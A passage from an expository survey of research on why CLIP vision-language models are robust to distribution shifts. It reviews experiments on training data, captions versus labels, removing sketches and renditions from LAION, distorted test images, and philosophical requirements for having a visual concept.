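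| Training distribution | Flickr photographs instead of ImageNet | Clear increase |

Comparing captions with labels required a dataset with both. Many of ImageNet's photographs came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and an old release of ImageNet listed their web addresses. Fang and colleagues used these to build ImageNet-Captions, which contains the photographers' titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 training images. The text is as untidy as most web text (one photograph of a payphone is titled "A Phone Call at Night"), but it contains the class name in 94% of cases.

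They then trained the same kind of image encoder on these photographs in two ways, once from the captions with CLIP's method and once from the class labels. The caption-trained model reached 31.5% on ImageNet and the label-trained model 48.7%. On most of the shifted tests, however, both kinds of model followed roughly the same line, far below that of OpenAI's CLIP, so learning from captions instead of labels had not improved robustness.

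Fang and colleagues partly tested whether fewer than half a million captions were too few for the effect of language to appear. They started the text encoder from the one in OpenAI's CLIP, which had already learned from 400 million image-text pairs. Accuracy went up but effective robustness didn't.

For the second main experiment they reversed the approach, starting with a dataset on which CLIP does show an advantage and removing most of the language. The dataset was YFCC-15M, about 15 million captioned Flickr photographs. They used an encoder trained on these photographs with SimCLR, a contrastive method that uses no text. SimCLR makes two altered versions of each picture, for instance by cropping and recolouring it, and trains the encoder to give the two versions similar embeddings and different pictures dissimilar ones.

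This encoder still needed class labels before it could classify images. To get them, the researchers searched each photograph's title and description for the names of ImageNet classes and kept those that matched exactly one class. This left about 1.7 million images, or 11.4% of the collection. They then fine-tuned the encoder on these images as an ordinary classifier.

| Training on YFCC-15M | ImageNet accuracy | Average accuracy under shift |
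|---|---|---|
| CLIP, with images and captions | 37.9% | 19.9% |
| SimCLR, then labels from text matching | 35.7% | 18.8% |

The two models had similar effective robustness, and both were above the line for ImageNet models. The second model's labels came from words in captions, so language still played some part in its training. But it had no text encoder and never processed a sentence, so its robustness could not have come from learning what captions mean.

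The prompt experiments show why random guessing is a useful comparison. Some wordings raised CLIP's effective robustness, but only by making it much less accurate. Fang and colleagues got the same change by mixing CLIP's answers with a random classifier's.

Fang and colleagues conclude that the training distribution determines CLIP's robustness almost entirely. Their experiments support this better for the models they trained than for CLIP. The largest dataset in their two main experiments had 15 million pairs, compared with CLIP's 400 million, and the models were not very accurate. They would have missed any benefit of language that appears only in much larger models. Testing causes one at a time can also miss causes that work only in combination.

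"Training distribution" is also a broad explanation, because it includes everything about which pictures are in the dataset. Fang and colleagues credit the greater diversity of web images. They showed that replacing ImageNet with Flickr photographs helps, but they did not vary diversity while keeping the source the same.

### Mixing sources of data

If diverse training data were enough to make a model robust, combining several sources should make it more robust than any single source does. Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Quality Not Quantity*, tested this with six sources of captioned images: Flickr (YFCC), general web pages (LAION and Conceptual Captions), Wikipedia, Reddit and stock photos (Shutterstock). They trained CLIP models with the same type of image encoder on each source, mostly using 5 to 15 million image-caption pairs.

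No source was best on every test. Shutterstock gave the best results on sketches, and Reddit gave the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet. On ImageNet-R, models trained on Shutterstock or the two general web collections did much better than the others. On ImageNetV2, all six sources produced practically the same line. An average over several shifts can therefore hide that a dataset helps with one shift but not another.

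Nguyen and colleagues then trained a model on 7.5 million pairs each from YFCC and LAION. On the tests where the two sources differed, its effective robustness lay between those of the models trained on either source alone, and changing the proportions moved it smoothly from one to the other. Using all 30 million pairs gave practically the same effective robustness as the 15-million mixture, so adding the second source diluted the effect of the better one even when the model saw just as much of the better source as a model trained on that source alone.

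They found the same pattern without joint training when they averaged the outputs of two separately trained models with equal weights. The average fell on the same line as a single model trained on an equal mixture of the two sources. A model trained on two sources evidently behaves much like an average of two models that were each trained on one.

This weakens the simple version of the diversity explanation. A mixture of Flickr and LAION is more varied than LAION alone by any ordinary standard, but it is the worse choice for some shifts. How a dataset's images relate to the test images matters more than how many sources they come from. The same experiments support Fang and colleagues' main claim, because robustness changed with the data even though all six sources had captions and the training method stayed the same.

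### Whether there is an advantage to explain

All of these comparisons use ImageNet as the standard test. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, object that this treats the models unequally, because the test pictures are more like the training data of a model trained on ImageNet than that of a model trained on Flickr or web pages. The ImageNet score of a Flickr or web model therefore understates how good it is on pictures like those it was trained on. As a result, the baseline predicts too low a score on the shifted test, and the model appears robust when it exceeds that prediction.

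They demonstrated the problem by changing the standard test from ImageNet to held-out YFCC images, which they labelled by matching captions with class names. They then used models' accuracy on these images to predict accuracy on ImageNetV2. YFCC models had looked more robust than ImageNet models when ImageNet was the standard, but this mostly reversed when YFCC was. Models looked more robust when the standard test came from a different source than their training data.

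Their remedy is to predict shifted accuracy from two standard tests, one for each training distribution. If a model scores $x$ on the first and $y$ on the second, the new baseline is

$$\beta(x,y)=\operatorname{logit}^{-1}\big(w_x\operatorname{logit}(x)+w_y\operatorname{logit}(y)+b\big).$$

The baseline is now a plane instead of a line, fitted to models trained on ImageNet, on the web data, and on mixtures of the two. The next table gives the average effective robustness, in percentage points, of 14 CLIP models trained on LAION data.

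| Shifted test | Predicted from ImageNet alone | Predicted from ImageNet and LAION |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 1.42 | −0.03 |
| ImageNet-R | 9.48 | −0.65 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8.71 | −1.10 |
| ObjectNet | 4.24 | 1.77 |
| Average | 5.96 | 0.00 |

For YFCC models, average effective robustness fell from 2.59 points to 0.77. Using both tests also made the predictions much more accurate. Among the models in the LAION comparison, ImageNet accuracy alone explained only about 22% of the variation on ImageNet-R, while accuracy on the two tests together explained 98%. A second variable nearly always improves a fit, but rarely by so much. Adding the second test also improved predictions for CLIP models that other groups had trained and that were not used in the fit. For two of these models, both trained on LAION, average effective robustness fell from 22.6 points to 1.3, although 7.5 points remained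 on ImageNet-R.

The method has its own assumptions, most of which Shi and colleagues state themselves:

- Researchers must know what data each model trained on. This excludes OpenAI's original CLIP.
- The two standard tests must be closer to each other than to the shifted tests. That is plausible for Flickr photographs and sketches but less clear for ImageNet and ImageNetV2.
- The models must follow a line or plane in the first place, and some distribution shifts show no such regularity.
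- The shifted tests must be unfamiliar to all the models, which is doubtful for sketches and paintings when a model has trained on the web.

The second standard test measures accuracy, but it also separates web-trained models from ImageNet models, so the fitted plane could absorb some of any real advantage that web-trained models have under shift. The models trained on mixtures make this less worrying, because their accuracy lies near the same plane. But all of the models trained on web data alone were CLIP models, so the method can't easily separate the effect of CLIP's training from the effect of the web data.

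Shi and colleagues disagree with Fang and colleagues less than they seem to. Someone choosing a model to classify sketches can reasonably prefer CLIP to an ImageNet model with the same ImageNet accuracy, since CLIP will probably make fewer mistakes. Shi and colleagues examined whether CLIP generalises unusually far from the kinds of images it trained on, and found hardly any evidence that it does. Both studies leave little robustness for language to explain.

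### Robustness to separate visual factors

A single test-set score also doesn't show what went wrong in individual pictures. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2024) used ImageNet-X, a version of ImageNet's test photographs labelled for factors such as unusual pose or colour. The paper defines *factor-level robustness*, much like effective robustness, as a model's accuracy on pictures with one factor beyond what its overall accuracy predicts. It compares 84 CLIP models with 127 ImageNet models.

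| CLIP compared with ImageNet models | Factors |
|---|---|
| More robust | Subcategory, smaller object, larger object, colour, shape, texture |
| About the same | Background |
| Less robust | Pose, object only partly in view |

The weakness with poses is surprising for a model promoted mainly for its robustness, but the measure doesn't allow a model to do better on every kind of picture. If two models have the same overall accuracy and one gets more of the unusual colours right, it must get more of some other pictures wrong. Factor-level robustness therefore shows which kinds of pictures a model gets wrong, but does little to predict how many mistakes it will make under a new shift.

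Which factors a model was robust to also depended on its training data. Models trained on LAION were more robust to unusual shapes than models trained on OpenAI's dataset, and less robust to unusual poses and backgrounds. Models trained on 80 million, 400 million and 2 billion LAION pairs all followed the same trend, so more data from the same source did not change which factors the models handled poorly.

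*A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)* (2024), an earlier paper by the same researchers, also used pictures that combine the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. CLIP models classified these pictures by shape more often than the other models did. The researchers suspect that learning to match images with text causes this, but they did not compare caption-trained and image-only models on the same pictures. Fine-tuning on ImageNet weakened the preference for shape, much as fitting a classifier to ImageNet reduced CLIP's effective robustness.

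### Later evidence on labels, captions and text encoders

Feuer, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget*, compared training on captions with training on labels at higher accuracies than Fang and colleagues had reached. They assembled images with both captions and labels for 100 ImageNet classes. An ordinary classifier trained on 2.4 million of these images was about as robust on their tests as a CLIP model with the same type of network trained on 400 million image-text pairs. Among their own models, those trained on labels were more robust than those trained on captions once the dataset was large enough for either kind to become accurate.

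They measured average accuracy on the shifted tests, which doesn't separate robustness from accuracy as effective robustness does. The classifier's task was also easier than CLIP's, because its builders had chosen the images for just these 100 classes. The result shows that a model can match CLIP on a limited task without captions or hundreds of millions of images, but only if its builders know the task beforehand.

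The evidence is mixed. Feuer and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which Santurkar and colleagues fitted classifiers to the features of pretrained models. In that setting, contrastive image-text models were more robust than SimCLR models, provided that the dataset was large enough and the captions were descriptive and consistent. This limits how far results from Flickr titles generalise. A model can learn little from a caption such as "A Phone Call at Night", but with better captions it may learn more than it would from the images alone.

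Image-only training has also advanced since SimCLR. Meta's DINOv3, from 2025, is a much larger vision model trained without captions. But it learned from different images than CLIP did, so any difference in their robustness could come from the images rather than from language. Fang and colleagues' experiment is more informative despite its age, because both of their YFCC models used the same collection of photographs.

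The newest experiment, in *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (Char, Domingo-Enrich and Balestriero, 2026), varied the size of the text encoder instead of removing it. It combined five image encoders with six text encoders and trained every combination on each of two datasets, of about 3 million and 11 million image-text pairs. For most image encoders, zero-shot performance rose with the size of the text encoder up to a point and then declined. With a standard image encoder of 86 million parameters and the larger dataset, the average score over 30 tasks and three training runs was 38.4% for a text encoder of 37 million parameters and 37.6% for one of 145 million.

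The decline also appeared on a group of shifted ImageNet tests that included sketches and renditions. Char and colleagues report accuracy on these tests without a baseline, so the result doesn't show a loss of effective robustness. But it counts against the idea that a more powerful language component automatically makes CLIP better on unfamiliar images.

The probable reason is overfitting. Larger text encoders were better at matching the training pairs but worse at matching captions and photographs from other collections. Char and colleagues took the model with the oversized text encoder and increased *weight decay*, a penalty on large parameter values. Increasing it for the text encoder alone raised the model's average by 2.3 points, while increasing it for the image encoder alone lowered the average.

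In linear-probe tests, larger text encoders generally improved the image embeddings or made no difference, and did not cause the decline seen in zero-shot tests. On the larger dataset, with all but the smallest image encoder, enlarging the text encoder improved probe results more than enlarging the image encoder did. A probe doesn't use the text encoder, so this benefit must have reached the image encoder through training.

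So the text side of CLIP affects what the image encoder learns. But larger text encoders left matching images and texts further apart, which hurts zero-shot classification. The probes did not include the shifted ImageNet tests, and embeddings that are better for ordinary classification may not be more robust. It is also unclear whether the decline occurs in models of current size. It was absent for the largest image encoder on the larger dataset, and Char and colleagues note that it might disappear with more data.

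### Collecting data and specifying tasks

Language can contribute to robustness without making the learned representation more robust, most importantly by influencing which images a model is trained on. Captions remove the need for consistent labels and so make it easier to train on varied images, which Fang and colleagues call an indirect effect of language. Search queries and language filters also affect which images are included in the dataset. A comparison that gives two models the same images can't detect this effect, because language has already influenced which images were chosen.

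Language can also improve robustness by improving the dataset, when an existing image-text model is used to choose the training images. Nguyen and colleagues point to LAION, whose builders used CLIP to discard web images that did not match their captions. New CLIP models trained on the filtered data were more robust to some shifts than the CLIP model used for the filtering.

Language also lets a user specify the task. When CLIP's developers used each test's own category names instead of pooling ImageNet classes, average effective robustness rose by 5 points. Most of the gain came on a few tests whose categories matched ImageNet's poorly. The images and the encoder stayed the same, so this part of the measured robustness came from the change in category names.

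Using written class names also avoids the need to fit a classifier to ImageNet, which can reduce robustness. When CLIP's developers fitted classifiers to between one and 128 labelled ImageNet photographs per class, CLIP lost more of its effective robustness as the number of photographs increased. With 16 per class, the classifier matched the one built from class names on ImageNet but was less robust under shift.

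Classifiers made from text are probably not inherently more robust than classifiers made from examples. In Fang and colleagues' YFCC experiment, the second model learned its classes from labelled pictures and was about as robust as CLIP. Those pictures were obtained using Flickr captions, not taken from ImageNet's labelled training set. Fitting a classifier closely to one narrow collection of images seems to reduce robustness, and using text is a convenient way to avoid that.

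## What lies outside a web-scale training set

An image is *out-of-distribution* for a model if images like it are improbable given the model's training data, so the term only has meaning relative to a particular training set. ImageNet-Sketch is known as an out-of-distribution test because its black-and-white sketches look so different from ImageNet's photographs. Whether it is also out-of-distribution for CLIP depends on how many sketches were in CLIP's training data, which came from the web, where sketches are common.

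Fang and colleagues argued that CLIP's robustness comes from its training images, but this could happen in two ways. Varied photographs might teach the model features that also work for drawings, or the model might have been trained on millions of drawings. To find out which, researchers have removed chosen images from the training data and trained CLIP again.

### Degrees of familiarity

Sketches, paintings and graphics with flat or simplified textures, together called *renditions*, are much more common in web-scale training data than in ImageNet. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) estimated their share of ImageNet's training set and of LAION-200M, a version of the web dataset LAION-400M without near-copies. By a strict count, renditions make up at least 7.9% of LAION-200M, or about 16 million images, and at least 0.4% of ImageNet's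 training set, or about 5,000 images. A looser count gives 13.9% and 1.2%.

A test image can also be familiar to different degrees. Suppose that the test image is a pencil sketch of a dog.

| Relation to the training set | What the training set contains | What is new in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate image | The same sketch, perhaps cropped | Nothing |
| Similar image | Other sketches of dogs | This particular drawing |
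| Familiar style | Sketches of cats and chairs, photographs of dogs | The combination of dog and sketch |
| Familiar object in an unfamiliar style | Photographs of dogs, no drawings at all | The style |

A *domain* is a group of images with a common style. A model shows *domain generalisation* when it handles a style that was missing from its training data, and a form of *compositional generalisation* when it handles a new pairing of a known object and a known style. Removing every duplicate from the training set would not be enough to test either ability. If the test images included a sketch of a dog, for example, plenty of other dog sketches would remain in the training set.

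### Duplicates and handwritten digits

CLIP's developers looked for duplicates themselves. Radford and colleagues ran a duplicate detector on 35 test datasets and divided each into images with a near-copy in the training data and images without one. They then compared accuracy on the whole dataset with accuracy on the clean part. If $f$ is the share of test images with a near-copy, the difference is

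$$\mathrm{acc}_{\text{all}}-\mathrm{acc}_{\text{clean}}=f\,(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{overlap}}-\mathrm{acc}_{\text{clean}}).$$

The median overlap between the test datasets and the training data was 2.2%. At that level, accuracy would have to be 30 points higher on the duplicates than on the other images to raise overall accuracy by 0.7 points. The largest estimated gain was 0.6 points, on a dataset of bird photographs with an overlap of 12.1%. On a test of identifying the country where a photograph was taken, the overlap was 21.5% but the gain was only 0.2 points, perhaps because the training captions often left out the location.

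The detector may have missed some copies, and nobody can check 400 million images by hand. The test images that have copies may also be easier or harder than the rest. In one video dataset, many of the "duplicates" were black frames between scenes, and CLIP scored about 20 points lower on the overlapping part. Still, copied test images are an unlikely explanation for CLIP's results.

The analysis does not address familiarity with a style of image, and an example from CLIP's developers suggests that this matters. CLIP reached 88% accuracy on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, which is worse than logistic regression on the raw pixels, one of the simplest classifiers. CLIP handled digitally rendered text well, and such text was common in its training data, but a search of the data found almost no images resembling MNIST's digits.

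The comparison is a little unfair to CLIP because the simple classifier learns from MNIST's own labelled digits, which makes the test in-distribution for it. CLIP's 88% is also far above the 10% that guessing would give, so something CLIP had learned did carry over to handwriting. But it is still a poor result on a very easy task. Radford and colleagues concluded that CLIP does little to fix the brittle generalisation of deep learning. They described the approach as a way round the problem, based on the hope that with enough varied data "all data will be effectively in-distribution", and called this a naive assumption.

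### Removing similar images

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, studied similar images as well as duplicates. They measured similarity as the cosine between two image embeddings from a CLIP model, which reflects both what a picture shows and how it looks. LAION-400M contained near-copies of 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch, while ImageNet's training set contained near-copies of 0.04%.

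CLIP was also more accurate on test sketches that were more similar to a training image. Its accuracy was about 35% when the closest training image had a similarity of 0.38 to the sketch, and up to 69% when the training data contained a duplicate. This alone doesn't prove that similar training images help, because a clear drawing of a common object may both have more lookalikes on the web and be easier to recognise.

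So they intervened. They combined LAION-200M with ImageNet's training images and then, for each test image, did the following:

1. Find the most similar image in ImageNet's training set and note its similarity, say 0.6.
2. Delete every LAION image whose similarity to the test image is above 0.6.

The remaining dataset has nearly 200 million images and is no closer to any test image than ImageNet is. CLIP was trained from scratch on several such datasets.

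| Images removed from the training set | Number removed | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50.2% | 72.9% |
| Too similar to ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 44.8% | 69.4% |
| Too similar to ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 46.9% | 69.5% |
| Too similar to any of six test sets | 12.4 million | 44.1% | 67.9% |

The losses are modest. The model in the second row scored 44.8% on ImageNet-Sketch, while an ordinary ImageNet model with the same ImageNet accuracy would score roughly 14%. On the other four test sets, removing similar images changed accuracy by less than 1% in relative terms, though there were few such images to remove. For ObjectNet, the test with unusual viewpoints and backgrounds, only about 266,000 LAION images were closer to the test images than ImageNet's were.

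Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that similar images are one factor in CLIP's performance but not the main one, and suggested that CLIP learns more general features from large and diverse data. They added that they had not measured true out-of-distribution performance. The deletion rule compares each LAION image with the nearest ImageNet photograph. Photographs are often not very close to sketches, but millions of drawings still fell below the cutoff and stayed in the training set. After the deletions for ImageNet-Sketch, about 8.9 million images remained within 10% of the cutoff, compared with 131,000 in ImageNet. The model was therefore retrained without the drawings most like the test sketches, but with a very large number that were only slightly less similar.

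### Removing a whole style

Removing a style requires some way of recognising it in 200 million images. For their 2024 study, Mayilvahanan and colleagues labelled 19,000 random LAION images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, based on texture. A photograph or realistic computer image that keeps fine texture counts as natural even if it has a watermark, while a tattoo on a clearly visible arm is ambiguous. They then trained classifiers on 13,000 of the labels and accepted only images that the classifiers could sort with 98% precision, as measured on held-out examples.

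This cleaning produced two training sets, LAION-Natural with about 57 million images and LAION-Rendition with about 16 million. The researchers cleaned the test sets in the same way, because they also contained images that didn't belong. In a hand-labelled sample of 1,000 images from ImageNet-R, which is supposed to consist of renditions, 22 were natural and 119 were ambiguous.

CLIP was then trained on 57 million images of different kinds. The scores are averages over five cleaned tests of natural images and seven of renditions.

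| Training images | Natural tests | Rendition tests |
|---|---|---|
| Natural only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million natural, 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random selection from LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Without renditions in training, accuracy on renditions fell by more than half, while accuracy on natural images rose slightly. In the middle row, replacing some of the natural images with clear renditions was enough to undo the loss. This is the most useful control because the natural-only set also lacks the many ambiguous images in LAION, such as collages, and their absence could otherwise have explained the loss.

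Effective robustness followed the same pattern. The model trained on natural images was as robust as models trained on ordinary LAION data on ObjectNet and two other tests of natural images, but much less robust on renditions. The diversity of web photographs therefore seems to help with new photographs, but most of CLIP's advantage on sketches and paintings comes from having such images in its training data.

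Training on natural images still helps a model recognise renditions. Guessing would score around 1% or less on these tests, so 17.8% shows substantial transfer. The more natural images a training set contained, the fewer renditions the researchers had to add to reach a given accuracy on renditions. Evidently, a model learns things about dogs from photographs that it can use for drawings of dogs once it has seen some drawings.

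The largest of these training sets is small by current standards. On most rendition tests, the model trained only on natural images was about 40% as accurate as a model trained on the same number of random images, and this ratio barely changed between 4 million and 57 million images. It is therefore plausible, but not established, that the loss would persist at a billion images.

### Why the two results agree

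The two studies' numbers don't conflict, although the 2024 study presents its result as a direct challenge to the earlier one. The earlier study's five authors all worked on the later one too. When the researchers ran their new classifiers on the 2023 dataset from which they had removed images similar to all six test sets, at least 6.4% of the remaining images, or more than 11 million, were renditions.

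CLIP still performed fairly well when the 2023 experiment removed the closest training matches to each test sketch, but it mostly failed when the 2024 experiment removed nearly every clear rendition. Together, the results suggest that a model needs to have seen drawings, though they need not closely resemble the test drawings. The second study overturns the more hopeful interpretation of the first, that the size and diversity of CLIP's training data had taught it to recognise objects in any style.

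### Controlled mixtures of styles and objects

In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) built training sets to test directly whether a model can use drawings of other things to recognise a drawing of a dog. They started with captioned photographs, mainly from Fang and colleagues' ImageNet-Captions, and added pictures from DomainNet, which shows the same classes in six styles: photographs, clipart, infographics, paintings, sketches and "quickdraw" doodles.

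They divided the classes into two groups, here called A and B. The test always consisted of group B in one style. The training sets were all of similar size and all contained photographs of both groups, but they differed in which styles and classes they included. These are the results for sketches.

| Added to the photographs | Accuracy on sketches of group B |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.5% |
| Sketches of group A | 19.2% |
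| Four other styles, both groups | 30.1% |
| Four other styles, both groups, and sketches of group A | 28.1% |
| Four other styles and sketches, both groups | 44.3% |

Adding four other styles raised accuracy by more than ten points, even though none of the added pictures was labelled a sketch. So CLIP can generalise to an unseen style if it has seen several others. When Kempf and colleagues added the styles one by one, some helped a great deal, some did little and some slightly reduced accuracy. Clipart and paintings differ in how closely they resemble sketches, so "unseen style" is a matter of degree. Even the best of these mixtures remained well below the 44.3% accuracy of the model that had seen sketches of the tested classes.

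Training on sketches of group A slightly lowered accuracy, by 0.3 points with few styles and by 2 points with many. This is surprising, because one would expect a model that has seen sketches of cats to do better on sketches of dogs than a model that has never seen a sketch.

Kempf and colleagues suspected that if every sketch in training shows a class from group A, the model learns to treat the sketch style itself as evidence for group A. It is then more likely to label a sketch of a dog, which is in group B, as a cat, which is in group A. The test included group A's classes among the possible answers, so this tendency led to mistakes.

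To test the idea, they replaced the group A sketches with sketches from ImageNet-Sketch of things that were not possible answers. Accuracy rose from 19.2% to 27.1% with photographs only, and from 28.1% to 36.9% with the other styles included. This fits the explanation, but the replacement sketches also came from a different dataset and showed different objects, so part of the gain may come from better or more varied sketches.

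The 36.9% result is the best evidence here for compositional generalisation. The model had seen photographs of the tested objects, the same objects in other styles, and sketches of unrelated objects, and it came within about seven points of a model trained on sketches of the tested objects. Kempf and colleagues propose that this ability also explains why CLIP lost only about five points on ImageNet-Sketch in the 2023 experiment. That seems likely to be part of the explanation, but the deletion rule in that experiment did not remove all sketches of a given object, so the model may also have learned from less similar sketches of the same object.

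Kempf and colleagues also trained ordinary classifiers on the same mixtures, with labels instead of captions. These became more robust as the number of styles grew, as CLIP did, but CLIP was consistently better. The researchers attribute CLIP's advantage to richer captions, citing other work. Since the images were held constant, the result is some evidence that language helps, though the models were small and the captions for the DomainNet pictures were only templates.

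### What happens inside the encoder

CLIP almost entirely failed to generalise from Quickdraw doodles of some objects to doodles of others. When trained on all the other styles plus doodles of the objects in group A, it classified 50.7% of group A doodles correctly but only 1.7% of group B doodles.

Kempf and colleagues first tested whether the captions were causing the low accuracy on group B. Half of the captions named the style, as in "a quickdraw of a dog", and the embeddings of doodles formed a separate cluster. After they retrained the model with captions that never mentioned the style, the doodle embeddings lay close to those of other pictures, but accuracy on group B was even lower, at 0.7%.

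They then looked at the steps leading to the final embedding. For each class in each style, they estimated how much each neuron in the image encoder contributes to the model's answer and kept the most influential ones. Next they traced which earlier neurons most influenced those. This produced a small network, or *circuit*, for each pairing of class and style, such as dogs in doodles or dogs in clipart. Two circuits are similar if they involve the same neurons connected in the same way.

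On a measure of this similarity, doodles scored 0.218 and the other styles 0.268. Activity in the encoder's intermediate layers also differed more for doodles. The model appears to have learned partly separate machinery for doodles, which produces embeddings in the right region for the objects it was trained on but helps little with others. For the styles on which CLIP did generalise, the researchers broke the final embeddings down into simpler features. Pictures of the same object in different styles shared more of their most important features when the training data were more diverse. The overlap rose by about seven percentage points for clipart and about four for sketches.

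Kempf and colleagues call shared features and circuits "crucial" for generalisation, but their evidence is correlational. The model did badly on only one style, doodles, and they did not test whether forcing it to share circuits improved its accuracy on them. The doodle result does show that well-aligned final embeddings do not guarantee generalisation.

### Images that the web is unlikely to contain

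Another approach leaves the training data unchanged and uses test images that are improbable even on the web. Older tests of synthetic shifts add blur, noise or compression artefacts to ImageNet photographs. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) found that LAION already contains many images like these. They designed six more unusual distortions and applied each at five strengths to photographs from ImageNet's validation set, sorted into 16 broad classes such as dog, boat and chair.

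Nineteen people also took the test in a laboratory. They saw each distorted picture for 2.5 seconds, then had two seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The next table gives the highest score for each distortion among the 18 models with a published breakdown, and the highest among the people.

| Distortion | Best model | Best person |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic: small pictures of matching colour replace the tiles of the image | 53.6% | 58.0% |
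| Glitch: strips of the image and its colour channels shift sideways | 78.2% | 78.7% |
| Vertical lines: short, bent line segments make up the image | 58.2% | 55.3% |
| Luminance checkerboard: neighbouring squares differ sharply in brightness | 98.6% | 63.4% |
| Geometric shapes: circles, squares and stars cover the image | 81.0% | 40.4% |
| Stickers: patches of other photographs cover the image | 53.4% | 35.7% |

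Averaged over all six distortions, the best single model scored 67.5% and the average person 47.0%, while guessing would score about 6%. A ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet scored 19.9%. GPT-4o scored 54.1% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 50.2%, but both models date from 2024, so their scores don't show what current systems can do.

It is hard to establish how improbable these images are. Li and colleagues offer three kinds of evidence. They easily found LAION images that resemble the older distortions. Their own images are further from LAION than the older ones are (about 70 versus about 40) on a standard statistical measure of the distance between two image collections. Models also do worse on the new test, but this is weak evidence, since a distortion can also be hard simply because it destroys the picture.

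Li and colleagues fine-tuned one CLIP-based model on other photographs with the same six distortions. Its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics and from 24.6% to 67.4% on stickers. The distorted pictures therefore still contained much usable information, and the model had done badly largely because it wasn't used to them.

The high scores are the most encouraging result so far for generalisation to unfamiliar images, but they are hard to interpret for three reasons. Many of the models had been fine-tuned on ImageNet, so they were very familiar with the kind of photograph under the distortions. Some had also learned by filling in hidden parts of images, which is good preparation for pictures covered in stickers even if no training image contained a sticker. Finally, the models may not have been recognising the object at all. At the highest strength, stickers cover about 92% of it, and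 Li and colleagues think some models used whatever background was still visible.

The pattern of mistakes also suggests that models and people work differently. Li and colleagues measured *error consistency*, which compares how often two observers are both right or both wrong ($p_o$) with how often this would happen by chance ($p_e$):

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Two observers who are each right 80% of the time would agree, by both being right or both being wrong, on 68% of images by chance. If they actually agree on 78%, $\kappa$ is about 0.31. Between models and people, $\kappa$ never rose much above 0.4, so a model that matches human accuracy on this test still fails on rather different images from those people get wrong.

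### What "beyond the training distribution" can mean

A claim that a model generalises beyond its training distribution needs to specify what was missing from the training data. If only the test images and their closest lookalikes were missing, the claim is well supported for CLIP. It is also fairly well supported for new combinations of a known object and a known style, if the training data include enough styles and don't teach the model to associate a style with the wrong objects. When a style was missing altogether, the evidence shows that models transfer partially but perform much worse than a model that has seen the style.

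A high score on sketches is not enough to show that a model trained on the web can generalise to a new domain, but such tests remain in use. *Bridging CLIP with DINO* (2026), which describes a method for adapting CLIP during testing, includes a sketch test among its "domain generalization" benchmarks. Ordinary CLIP already scores about 86% on it, and the method adds three points. The improvement may be useful, but sketches are hardly a new domain for CLIP.

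When developers keep the training data secret, researchers can only try to choose test images unlike those in it. Recent photographs avoid duplicates of the training images, but they can still show familiar kinds of subject. Deliberately strange images are a better test, at least until developers start training on them, though a model may pass by using cues in the background.

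## What it takes to have a visual concept

Most philosophers use "concept" to mean a component of thoughts. The thought that apples are sweet and the thought that this apple is rotten both contain the concept of an apple. Philosophers disagree about what someone must be able to do to have that concept. The table lists five candidate requirements, each of which a model could meet to a greater or lesser degree.

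| Requirement | In the case of apples | Who treats it as necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Telling apples from other things | Recognitional accounts, such as H. H. Price's in *Thinking and Experience* (1953) |
| Recognition across formats | Recognising a photograph, a drawing and the written word | No major account in this strong form, though some require being able to think of apples when none is in view |
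| Relevant features | Responding to the apple, not to the fruit bowl around it | Informational accounts, such as Fred Dretske's in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), on which a state represents whatever it reliably indicates under the right conditions |
| A place among other concepts | Knowing that a Granny Smith is an apple and an apple is a fruit | Inferentialist accounts, such as Robert Brandom's in *Articulating Reasons* (2000) |
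| Free combination | Being able to think of a heavy apple or a blue one | Gareth Evans, in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982) |

Brandom's standard example is a parrot that squawks "red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot can tell red from other colours, but in his view it has no concept of red, because it does not know that red things are coloured or that they aren't green.

Most of these requirements have prominent opponents. Hilary Putnam wrote in 1975 that he could not tell an elm from a beech, yet his word "elm" still referred to elms, because he could rely on people who know the difference. Blind people and children who can't read have the concept of an apple. Jerry Fodor, in *Concepts* (1998), denied that having a concept requires any particular piece of knowledge, such as that apples are fruit. A model that fails one of these requirements therefore lacks the concept only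 on some accounts.

Evans's requirement is called the *generality constraint*. Someone who can think that *a* is F must also be able to think that *a* is G, for every property G they have a conception of, and that *b* is F, for every *b* they can think about. So a person who can think that the apple is red and that the piano is heavy can also think that the apple is heavy and that the piano is red. Evans made an exception for combinations that make no sense. Recognition tests can't measure this ability. Measuring it requires pictures that each contain several objects and properties.

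### Telling instances from non-instances

CLIP's accuracy figures measure how well it chooses among supplied captions, and a model can choose well without being able to reject a picture that fits none of them. Ranking pictures by how well they match a single class name comes closer to testing discrimination. *From What to How* (2025) does this by measuring the probability that a random picture of the class scores higher than a random distractor, which would be 0.5 for a model that guessed.

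To find good distractors, the researchers looked for components of CLIP that contribute unusually strongly to confident answers, then checked by hand what those components respond to. They found over 220 failures of four kinds: ambiguous names such as "crane", compound names such as "Egyptian cat", writing in the picture, and misleading visual cues. CLIP handled the visual cues better than linear classifiers did, but it was much worse with ambiguous names and writing. The ambiguity comes partly from the class name, since a classifier trained on labelled photographs of cranes doesn't depend on which sense of the word is meant. More detailed prompts helped, and larger CLIP models did better.

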